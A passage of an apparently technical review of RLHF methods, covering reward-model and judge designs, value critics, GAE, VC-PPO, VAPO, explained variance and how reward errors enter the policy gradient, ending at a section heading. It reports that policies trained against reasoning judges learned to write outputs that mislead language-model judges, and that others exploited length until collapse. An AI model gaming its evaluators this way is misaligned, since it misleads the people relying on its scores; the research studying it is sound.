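| Design | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Hybrid, each part trained for its own goal | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| Hybrid, both parts trained for one goal | 82.8% | 72.1% |

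Most of the improvement on PPE came from combining reasoning with a scalar head, and the shared goal added little. The policy trained with the shared-goal hybrid won 58.5 per cent of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model, but only 51.5 per cent against the one trained with the generative judge. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment once, with another language model picking the winners.

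### Judging well and training well

A more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges' accuracy with their ability to train policies for creative writing. They took pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as preferred. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs to choose between stories without reasoning. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs. The gold model then labelled about 22,000 pairs of stories to train smaller judges.

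These judges had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, with two versions at each size. One was trained with supervised learning to give only a verdict, and the other was trained with GRPO to reason. The reasoning version agreed with the gold model more often at every size. At 4 billion parameters, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent, while imitating a larger model's reasoning reached only 64.7 per cent. A reward bonus for being right in both presentation orders had almost no effect, because it doubled the reward of every correct attempt in a group and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled this out.

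Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the program discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. Throughout training, the gold model compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. On this scale, a policy with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of comparisons.

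The judges without reasoning trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead from judging without reasoning (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
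| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the recorded comparisons, not how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. Training the judge for longer could produce a worse policy. An early version of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. Using a larger judge generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

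One possible explanation is that the accuracy test used stories written by people, while the judges compared stories written by a changing policy. Two equally accurate judges can also make mistakes on different pairs, and some pairs change the policy more than others. Raychev and colleagues did not measure either effect.

The experiment cannot show that reasoning itself caused the difference, because the two versions of each judge also had different training objectives. The gold model may also have favoured policies trained by judges like itself, since it learned from Reddit votes, belonged to the same Qwen3 family as the judges and gave its verdicts without reasoning. In a follow-up, a different Qwen3 model preferred the stories from the policies trained without reasoning in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to settle the question. The higher-rated policy was also repetitive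 in one setting, where 94 per cent of its stories opened with the same line.

Liu and colleagues got the opposite result on general prompts, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold model. With judges that did not reason, the policy's reward kept rising while its gold score eventually fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored highly with the gold model, but they had learned to write outputs that mislead language model judges. One 8-billion-parameter policy used such outputs to win about 90 per cent of its creative writing comparisons on Arena-Hard v2.

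In both studies, the more successful judges worked like the gold model that graded the policies, so the results may partly reflect that similarity. Raychev and colleagues' gold model did not reason, while Liu and colleagues' did, and their reasoning judges did well only after learning from its written reasoning. The studies also used different training algorithms and prompts. Human ratings of the policies' responses would better test which kind of judge to use.

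## The value critic and credit for each token

Reward models and judges usually score only complete responses, but the policy gradient requires an advantage for every token. Suppose a policy writes a 300-token solution to a mathematics problem, makes its first mistake at token 200 and gets a reward of 0, the same as it would for a mistake in the first line. GRPO gives all 300 tokens the same negative advantage, so training makes the 199 correct tokens before the mistake less likely, as well as the mistake itself.

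These errors average out over enough samples, because sound opening steps also appear in solutions that succeed. But longer responses tend to need more samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on the variance of a simple policy gradient estimate that grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A value critic can reduce the noise by giving more credit to tokens that raise its prediction of the final reward than to tokens that lower it.

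### From predictions to advantages

The critic tries to learn the value function of the current policy:

V(s_t) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ]

As before, s_t is the prompt plus the response so far, and r_t is the reward for the token at position t. The average is over all the ways the policy might finish the response. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, but it is usually 1 in RLHF. If only the last token has a reward, V(s_t) is the average score of responses that begin this way.

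The temporal-difference (TD) error measures how far one token changed the prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so V(s_{t+1}) is zero and the actual reward takes its place. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors from the current token onwards, giving later ones less weight:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

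The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit a token gets for what happens after it. Take a response of three tokens with a final reward of 1 and no discounting, in which the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 before the three tokens:

| Token | Value before it | TD error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.1 |
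| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.395 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the value before that token. With λ = 0, each advantage is just that token's own TD error, and the second token gets the largest one. The estimate then relies on the critic's next prediction instead of the actual outcome, which is called bootstrapping. A lower λ usually makes the advantages less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors.

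A failed response shows the difference more clearly. If the critic predicts 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 and the final reward is 0, the advantages are +0.4, −0.7 and −0.2 with λ = 0, but −0.5, −0.9 and −0.2 with λ = 1. The first token improved the chances of success, yet λ = 1 penalises it for the second token's mistake. This penalty is noise that averages out over many samples. If the critic is right, nine in ten continuations after the first token succeed, so the token's average advantage with λ = 1 is also +0.4.

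### How the critic learns

After each batch, the training program compares the critic's prediction at every token with a target G_t and minimises the squared error:

L = ½ ( V_φ(s_t) − G_t )²

φ now stands for the critic's parameters. The simplest target is the return that the response actually obtained from that token onwards. The alternative is to add the GAE advantage to the critic's earlier prediction, which makes the target partly bootstrapped when λ is below 1.

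Many implementations also limit how far a prediction can move on one batch. Lambert gives this version, where V_old is the critic's prediction when the policy generated the response:

L = ½ max( (V_φ − G_t)², (clip(V_φ, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − G_t)² )

Suppose the old prediction is 0.5, the target is 1 and ε is 0.2. Once the new prediction passes 0.7, the loss stops pushing it up. If earlier updates have instead lowered the prediction to 0.2, the loss applies the full correction.

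Because standard PPO deducts the KL penalty token by token, the return that the critic has to predict is:

G_t = r̂(x, y) − β Σ_{k≥t} log( π_θ(y_k | s_k) / π_ref(y_k | s_k) )

If the reward model scores the response 1.2, the logarithms for the remaining tokens add up to 3, and β is 0.1, the critic's target is 1.2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.9. The target excludes penalties on tokens already written, because later tokens cannot change them. GRPO usually adds the penalty directly to the loss, so it stays out of the advantage.

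### What goes wrong with a reward model as the starting point

OpenAI started InstructGPT's critic from the reward model's weights. A reward model has already learned what people prefer, but only its score at the last token is trained, so its outputs at earlier tokens aren't trained to predict the final score.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that these outputs tended to be lower early in a response, probably because the text there is less complete. Suppose every partial response has a 50% chance of success, so that no token deserves credit, but the critic's successive values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. With λ = 0.95, the average advantages are then 0.39, 0.20 and 0. The values rise only because the response gets longer, and the earliest tokens receive most of the false credit.

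Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance were training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason at length about mathematics. With standard PPO, its responses became much shorter soon after training started, and its accuracy fell. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, which did not favour short responses, so they traced the collapse to the biased advantages.

They also questioned the usual λ of 0.95. That setting came from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode and their sum is noisy. In language model training, the main reward usually arrives once, at the end. A token 100 positions earlier receives it with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If the critic's targets also use λ = 0.95, the critic learns the values of early tokens mostly from its own predictions.

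### VC-PPO and VAPO

Yuan and colleagues proposed Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), which makes two changes. It first freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the critic on their actual returns. Then, during policy training, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets but keeps λ = 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They reason that a squared-error loss works well with noisy targets, but the policy gradient does not.

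After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6 per cent with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 per cent with 100 and 25.1 per cent with 150. The researchers suspect that the critic overfitted at 150 steps.

A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and made the policy's λ depend on the response's length l:

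λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

Each TD error contributes substantially to the credit of about the 1/(1 − λ) tokens before it, and this formula sets that number to αl. VAPO uses α = 0.05, so credit reaches back over about 5 per cent of the response. For a 10,000-token response, λ is 0.998 and credit reaches back 500 tokens, compared with 20 when λ is fixed at 0.95. For a 200-token response, λ is only 0.9.

Both projects removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. The scores are percentages on AIME, with somewhat different settings in the two columns:

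| Version | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without critic pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate λ for policy and critic | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | does not apply | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Critic-free method | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO, a refinement of GRPO) |

Critic pretraining made by far the largest difference in VAPO. The row on separate λ values is harder to interpret. VC-PPO's score in that row and two of its three other measures match those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks, so for VC-PPO the row probably shows the benefit of a lower λ for the policy. The policy scored 41.3 with λ = 0.95 and 41.9 with λ = 0.99. Yue and colleagues attribute VAPO's drop in score to the reward fading on its way back to early tokens, which suggests that they lowered the critic's λ instead.

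VAPO's lead over DAPO comes partly from changes other than the critic. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and without this it scored 54. It normally samples 16 responses per prompt, as a critic-free method would, but it still scored 55 when it used 16 times as many prompts and sampled one response for each. With a longer context, VC-PPO beat GRPO on AIME, with 48.8 against 38.9, but scored slightly lower on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with 48.8 against 49.4.

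Researchers have also pretrained critics on the starting policy's own returns outside language models. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 simulated robot tasks. It improved sample efficiency by an average of 30.9 per cent over pretraining the policy alone.

### Sampled responses as the baseline

RLOO and GRPO avoid these problems by using the scores of other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, gives RLOO's advantages multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses.

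RLOO's estimate of a response's advantage is unbiased, according to the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). But it does not divide credit among the response's tokens. *Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes VinePPO, which keeps token-level credit but replaces the critic with Monte Carlo values, the average rewards of continuations sampled from intermediate points in the response.

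| | Value critic (PPO) | Other responses (RLOO, GRPO) | Sampled continuations (VinePPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra network | One, often as large as the policy | None | None |
| Sampling | One response per prompt is enough | At least two per prompt, often 16 | Several continuations from each chosen point |
| Credit within a response | Can differ for every token | The same for every token | Can differ between steps |
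| Main weakness | Errors in the critic's predictions | Noise, and no signal if all rewards are equal | The cost of generating continuations |

A critic takes up more memory than a frozen reward model of the same size, because the program must also store its gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Whether dropping the critic saves GPU time overall depends on how much of that time goes to generating responses. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, generation took about 80 per cent of GRPO's estimated GPU time. In that setting, a critic that reduces the number of responses needed could save more GPU time than it uses.

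### Head-to-head results

Most of the direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use automatically checked rewards, so they provide little evidence about how a reward model's errors affect critics. Wei and colleagues conducted the largest, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They found that the better method depended on the batch size, meaning the number of responses used for each policy update.

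With a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. For the terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the two methods performed equally well at 2,048. PPO's advantage shrinks because larger batches average out noise but leave the critic's systematic errors in place.

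The amount of computation followed the same pattern. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less computation. However, each terminal result comes from a single training run, and Wei and colleagues gave the critics the reference solutions or the hidden tests, information that is rarely available when training on human preferences.

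PPO also compared better with GRPO at large batch sizes when it relied less on the critic. Wei and colleagues set λ with VAPO's formula, in which a smaller α means more reliance on the critic, and tried α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. On mathematics, GRPO overtook PPO with α at 0.1 from a batch size of 1,024, but only drew level with PPO at the two higher values. VAPO itself used an α of 0.05, which relies on the critic even more. It used 512 responses per update, so its lead over critic-free methods might have been smaller with larger batches.

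Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, compared a critic trained on one response per prompt with Dr. GRPO using 16 responses per prompt. Both had the same total number of responses, so the critic-based method covered 16 times as many prompts. It did better on held-out mathematics problems after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two changes distinguished it from an ordinary critic-based recipe. The first keeps predictions inside the known range of the reward:

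V_φ = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · ( ½ + arctan(z)/π )

Here z is the critic's raw output, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The bound suits RLHF less well, because a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores have no fixed range. The second change is to stop dividing the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. As the policy approaches its best performance, the true advantages shrink, and the division inflates the remaining noise. Qi and colleagues report that their recipe also improved training with rewards based on written criteria.

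In Shan, Zhong and colleagues' *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), models trained with a critic also learned mathematics from fewer samples than models trained without one. The best results over a long training run came from a critic that reasons in writing before rating the policy's chance of success from 0 to 10. The researchers give it the policy's size and recent success rate to keep its ratings calibrated to the current policy.

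*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) came closest to ordinary RLHF. It trained customer-service models against a reward model fitted to annotated dialogues, although the annotations were not necessarily preference pairs. Under both standard methods, PPO and GRPO, the models learned to write longer responses and then collapsed. Their average score on three measures of success in conversations with GPT-4o fell from 85.9 per cent to 40.1 per cent with PPO and 36.2 per cent with GRPO. The ordinary critic used in PPO therefore gave little protection against a flawed reward.

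Zhu and colleagues' method, VRPO, peaked at 88.1 per cent and finished at 83.8, and its responses stayed about the same length. VRPO passes the critic's hidden state through a noisy summary and penalises the information that gets through, which makes the critic less likely to fit accidental features of the reward. It also keeps a frozen language-model output layer on the critic and adds losses that tie the hidden state to the meaning of the text.

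In a second experiment, the researchers trained on mathematics and science questions, treating the majority answer among several attempts as correct, so many rewards were wrong. With a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, PPO averaged 20.6 per cent, GRPO 14.4 and VRPO 25.1. Dr. GRPO reached 23.7 without a critic, so some of GRPO's weakness under noisy rewards may come from dividing by the standard deviation rather than from the lack of a critic.

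VRPO's protection against a bad reward probably comes from bootstrapping, which replaces part of the reward's influence on each token with the critic's prediction. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, and subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so the policy would still learn to maximise the flawed score.

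## How accurate value critics are

A value critic makes the policy gradient less noisy only if its predictions are close to the policy's expected returns. Researchers check this in two main ways. Explained variance compares the critic's predictions with the returns of responses already sampled for training. Monte Carlo values average the results of many continuations from one partial response, which takes far more compute but tests the critic at that specific point in the response. Nearly all the published results come from tasks with automatically checked rewards, such as mathematics, code and puzzles.

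### Explained variance

Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

Explained variance is 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G), where G is the return from a given token onwards, V is the critic's prediction at that token, and the variances are taken over all the tokens in a batch. It is 1 for a critic that predicts every return exactly and 0 for one that always predicts the same number, and it has no lower limit. With λ = 1 in generalised advantage estimation, G − V is the advantage, so an explained variance of 0.6 means that the variance of the advantages is 60 per cent lower than with a constant baseline, as Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *Le Critique*.

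Even a perfect critic usually scores below 1, because the policy picks its remaining tokens at random. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, separate the sources of variation:

EV = (S − E) / (S + N)

S is the variance of the true values across partial responses, E is the variance of the critic's errors, and N is the noise from how the policy happens to finish. Suppose half of the partial responses have a 20 per cent chance of success and the other half an 80 per cent chance. Then S is 0.09 and N is 0.16, so a perfect critic has an explained variance of 0.36. If the critic's errors also have a variance of 0.09, its explained variance is 0. With larger errors, it is negative, and the critic adds more noise than it removes. The sign of explained variance is therefore easier to interpret than its size.

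Explained variance ignores any constant error, so adding 0.3 to every prediction leaves it unchanged. It can also be high for a critic that provides no information about individual steps. Suppose the policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time on half of the prompts and 10 per cent on the rest. A critic that predicts 0.9 at every token for the easy prompts and 0.1 for the hard ones has an explained variance of 0.64. RLOO and GRPO get the same information by averaging the rewards of other responses to the prompt. Pan and colleagues exclude differences between prompts by calculating explained variance among responses to the same prompt.

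### Explained variance during training

Critics often score very poorly at first. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal (*T1*, 2026). In an early run with an untrained critic, explained variance started at −33.6, so the advantages had almost 35 times the variance they would have had with a constant baseline. Explained variance was negative in 30 of the 58 logged steps.

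The main run started with a critic that had already been trained alongside a policy for one pass through about 15,000 tasks. Only the critic was kept from this warm-up. Its explained variance in the main run never went below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. Comparing this with the early run does not show how much of the improvement came from the warm-up, because the two runs also used different tasks and rewards. The early run rewarded only complete success, while the main run rewarded the number of tests passed. Some tasks had only a few tests and others about 35, so the critic could probably predict part of the reward from the size of the task.

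Better explained variance did not always produce a better policy. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's. Explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They suspect the tasks were the problem, because a critic cannot reveal partial progress on hard tasks if nearly every attempt gets a reward of zero.

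Other experiments found a closer connection between the critic's accuracy and the policy's performance. When Pan and colleagues added random noise to a trained critic's predictions in a grid game called FrozenLake, the policy did worse the more noise they added. Their method uses the critic when explained variance is positive and the average return otherwise. It beat PPO and GRPO on all four tasks. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it succeeded 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 31.4 for PPO and 15.6 for GRPO. On mathematics it scored 41.6, compared with 37.3 for PPO and 37.9 for GRPO.

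Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics information that the policy did not have, such as the solved grid in Sudoku. Explained variance rose in all four of their experiments, and the policy improved most in Sudoku, where explained variance rose most. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained models to use tools, found that explained variance on held-out responses rose from 0.52 to 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter critic and from 0.48 to 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The paper's method, which calculates credit from differences between the critic's predictions, overtook ordinary PPO at about the time explained variance passed 0.6.

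### Monte Carlo values

To check a critic at one point, researchers keep the partial response s_t fixed, let the current policy finish it K times and average the rewards:

V_MC(s_t) = (1/K) Σ_k R(y⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here y⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th completed response and R is its reward. The average is an unbiased estimate of the true value. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the true chance of success is p, its standard error is √( p(1 − p)/K ). The error is largest when p is 0.5:

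| Continuations | Standard error of one value | Standard error of the difference between two values |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| 32 | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

Even with 128 continuations from each of two points, a measured change of less than about 0.12 could easily be chance.

This precision takes a lot of computation. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, checked 64 responses at 19 points each, with 128 to 256 continuations per point, or at least 155,000 in total. The results also go out of date as the policy changes, and they don't measure the critic's accuracy between the chosen points. With a learned reward, they show only how well the critic predicts the reward model's score.

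Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that PPO's critics were barely better than random guessing at ranking alternative next steps in mathematics problems. They also found that most steps hardly changed the probability of success. A critic that predicts almost no change will therefore be nearly right most of the time, so its average error can be low even if it fails at the few steps that matter.

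### Value flattening

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with PPO and found what they call value flattening. As training went on, the critic got better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. Monte Carlo values sometimes jumped between neighbouring points in a response while the critic's predictions hardly moved, or moved the other way. In FrozenLake, where the true values were available for comparison, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze got larger.

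Part of their explanation comes from the critic's loss. With λ = 1, no KL penalty and a single reward R at the end, every token in a response has the same target. Let v_t be the prediction at token t and v̄ the average prediction over the T tokens. Each error splits into two parts:

v_t − R = (v̄ − R) + (v_t − v̄)

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens produces two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term contains the average of v_t − v̄, which is zero, so

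(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

If a critic predicts success probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at three tokens of a successful response, its mean squared error is 0.31, whereas predicting 0.5 at all three would give 0.25. The extra 0.06 is the variance of the predictions, which the loss penalises even when the true chance of success rose during the response.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic's expected squared error at any partial response is smallest when it predicts that response's true value, so a flat critic is not necessarily the best one. If 80 per cent of continuations succeed from some point, the best prediction there is 0.8, whatever the critic predicts elsewhere. But each long partial response usually appears only once in training, with a single outcome. The critic must therefore generalise from similar partial responses, and the penalty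 on variation can have more influence.

Li and colleagues also point out that the text before neighbouring tokens is nearly identical, so the critic's hidden states and gradients at those tokens are similar. An update at one token therefore tends to move the predictions around it in the same direction.

### Training the critic at fewer points

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose applying the critic's loss at only three points, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through a response, plus a fourth at 95 per cent in long responses. The critic still makes a prediction at every token. Its squared error against Monte Carlo values fell by 36 per cent at the first point, 11 per cent at the second and 21 per cent at the third. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because the loss was applied at these same points.

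The policy also improved, averaging 45.6 per cent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 37.6 for ordinary PPO and 39.3 for GRPO. The gain was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 50.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 for ordinary PPO and 47.9 for GRPO.

The penalty on variation cannot be the whole explanation. With three randomly placed points, which restrict the penalty just as much, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored only 36.6, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Covering the end of the response also mattered. Without the extra point at 95 per cent, the score fell to 44.1 and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1 to 18 per cent.

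### Predicting changes instead of values

Wang and colleagues tested whether critics can predict if a step raises or lowers the chance of success. They compared predictions with Monte Carlo values at nine points per response, using about 5.9 million continuations in total. Early in training, an ordinary PPO critic predicted the direction correctly 50.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance. By the last check, this had fallen to 45.9 per cent. Even a perfect critic would score well below 100 per cent, because many steps barely change the chance of success, and sampling noise then largely determines whether the Monte Carlo values rise or fall.

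Their method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), builds each prediction from a series of changes. When the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds V(s_{t+1}) = log-odds V(s_t) + log( P(y_t | s_t, success) / P(y_t | s_t, failure) )

If a token is twice as likely in continuations that succeed as in those that fail, it doubles the odds of success, raising a value of 0.5 to 0.67. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability with the logistic function. The critic learns only from final outcomes, so its numbers may not match the true likelihood ratios.

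TPPO's critic identified the direction of changes slightly more accurately than the ordinary critic. With a fixed policy and the same loss for both critics, accuracy was 52.7 per cent for TPPO and 50.7 per cent for the ordinary design. When Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9 and 51.1 per cent.

The policies improved much more than that. Average scores in mathematics rose from 34.6 to 41.6 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter one. Better tracking of individual steps probably does not explain all of the improvement. TPPO's predictions were also closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position the researchers checked on test problems, so a better overall estimate of the chance of success may have mattered more.

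### Larger critics and critics that reason

Making critics larger may not make them more accurate. Shan and colleagues trained scalar critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy would solve mathematics problems. They trained each size ten times with different random seeds. The average error was similar at every size, and results varied sharply between seeds. They had tuned the learning rate and the amount of training for each size, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to be the main reason for these results.

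Complexity theory suggests one reason scalar critics may be inaccurate. A scalar critic makes its prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have shown that transformers with limited numerical precision can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which covers what circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute. The larger class P covers every problem a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with input size. Feng and Zhong constructed decision problems in which calculating the optimal value is as hard as anything in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, no critic with fixed depth and layer widths that grow only polynomially with input size can represent all of these values. Letting the critic write out its reasoning removes this limit in principle, because it can then build on its earlier output and take more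 steps in sequence.

That theorem shows that hard cases exist, but half-written mathematics solutions may not be among them. It concerns the exact value under the best possible policy, whereas PPO needs only a rough value under the current one, and visible signs of confusion or progress may be enough to estimate that. The guarantee for written reasoning also lets the reasoning get longer as the problem grows, while Shan and colleagues' generative critic wrote about 300 tokens per judgement. The Sudoku result from Venkatraman and colleagues gives the argument some indirect support, since a scalar critic predicted much better when it did not have to work out the solution itself.

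In practice, reasoning did help. The errors of generative critics fell steadily with size and varied less between seeds. Shan and colleagues also tested how often each kind of critic picked the best of several possible next passages, according to Monte Carlo values:

| Passages to choose from | Chance | Scalar critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
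| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

On problems like those in training, the generative critic's squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for the scalar critic. The researchers estimated each true value from only 16 continuations, which adds as much as 0.016 to both figures, so the true relative difference is probably larger. On harder competition problems, the generative critic's error was about half the scalar critic's.

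GPT-5, prompted to make the same predictions without being trained for them, had an error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained 8-billion-parameter generative critic. A strong model can tell whether a solution looks promising, but to predict whether the policy will finish it correctly, it also needs to know how good the policy is.

The generative critic had a modest effect on the final policy, which averaged 51.9 per cent on six mathematics tests. VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained scalar critic, averaged 50.9 over three runs, and GRPO averaged 50.0. Shan and colleagues report only one full run of their method, and the best of the three VC-PPO runs reached 51.2. They estimate that their method needs 2.1 times as much computation per training step as PPO.

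### Preference scores instead of checked answers

Some of these findings should carry over to RLHF, because the loss splits in the same way for any single score at the end of a response, wherever the score comes from, and neighbouring tokens overlap just as much. When PPO deducts a KL penalty at each token, the targets differ slightly, so training pushes the critic towards predictions that follow the remaining penalty instead of a completely flat line.

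A critic can learn to predict the errors of a frozen scalar reward model, because the model always gives the same response the same score. A generative judge that samples its reasoning may score the same response differently each time. This noise increases N in Pan and colleagues' formula, which brings explained variance closer to zero without changing its sign.

Explained variance across prompts could be especially misleading with preference scores. Because each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant, a critic could explain much of the variance in a mixed batch from the type of prompt alone. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this effect.

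Preference scores also have no fixed range, so the standard error of a Monte Carlo value depends on how widely the scores vary. If their standard deviation is 2, the standard error with 128 continuations is about 0.18. Critics that predict a chance of success would need changes to handle these scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TPPO's formula assumes a final reward of 0 or 1.

The spread of scores can also differ greatly between prompts. A prompt whose scores have four times the standard deviation of another's adds sixteen times as much noise to a squared-error loss. In *EasyPPO*, Gonzalez (2026) found that such prompts can dominate the critic's updates, and gave them less weight. This and two other changes improved on PPO's best score by 14.9 per cent on coding tasks with continuous rewards and by 2.3 per cent on mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1. The tasks differed in other ways,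 so the larger gain may not be due to the type of reward.

There is little direct evidence of how accurate critics are in preference training. *Back to Basics* (2024) varied λ in PPO with rewards based on human feedback. The reward was highest with λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased and training relied more on the critic's predictions. Inaccurate critics would produce this pattern, but the experiment did not measure their accuracy. It is also unclear how sharply the expected score changes within an ordinary response. One wrong step can ruin a mathematics solution, but a reader's opinion of an essay may form more gradually, in which case a critic whose predictions barely change would do less harm.

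## How errors in the reward and the critic enter the policy gradient

The policy gradient weights each response by its reward, so training reinforces a response too strongly when its score is too high. The harm depends on how often the policy writes that response and on how the alternatives score.

### The error as a covariance

For one prompt, let e(y) = r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) be the reward model's error on response y. The gradient is linear in the reward, so

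gradient under r̂ = gradient under r* + E[ e(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The KL penalty is the same in both gradients. Because ∇ log π_θ averages to zero under the policy, the extra term is a covariance:

E[ e(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ] = Cov( e(y), ∇ log π_θ(y | x) )

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the whole policy gradient as a covariance in this way. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) splits the gradient into the same two parts and points out that the optimiser cannot distinguish between them.

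If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the error has zero covariance with the gradient of the response's log-probability, so it drops out of the policy gradient. Pairwise comparisons leave this constant undetermined. An error proportional to the true reward changes the gradient's magnitude but not its direction. Other errors change the direction when they are larger for some of the policy's likely responses than for others. For example, if the reward model gives extra credit for length, the gradient gains a component towards longer responses.

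The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so errors on text the policy doesn't write have no effect unless training makes that text more likely.

### Three responses and four sets of scores

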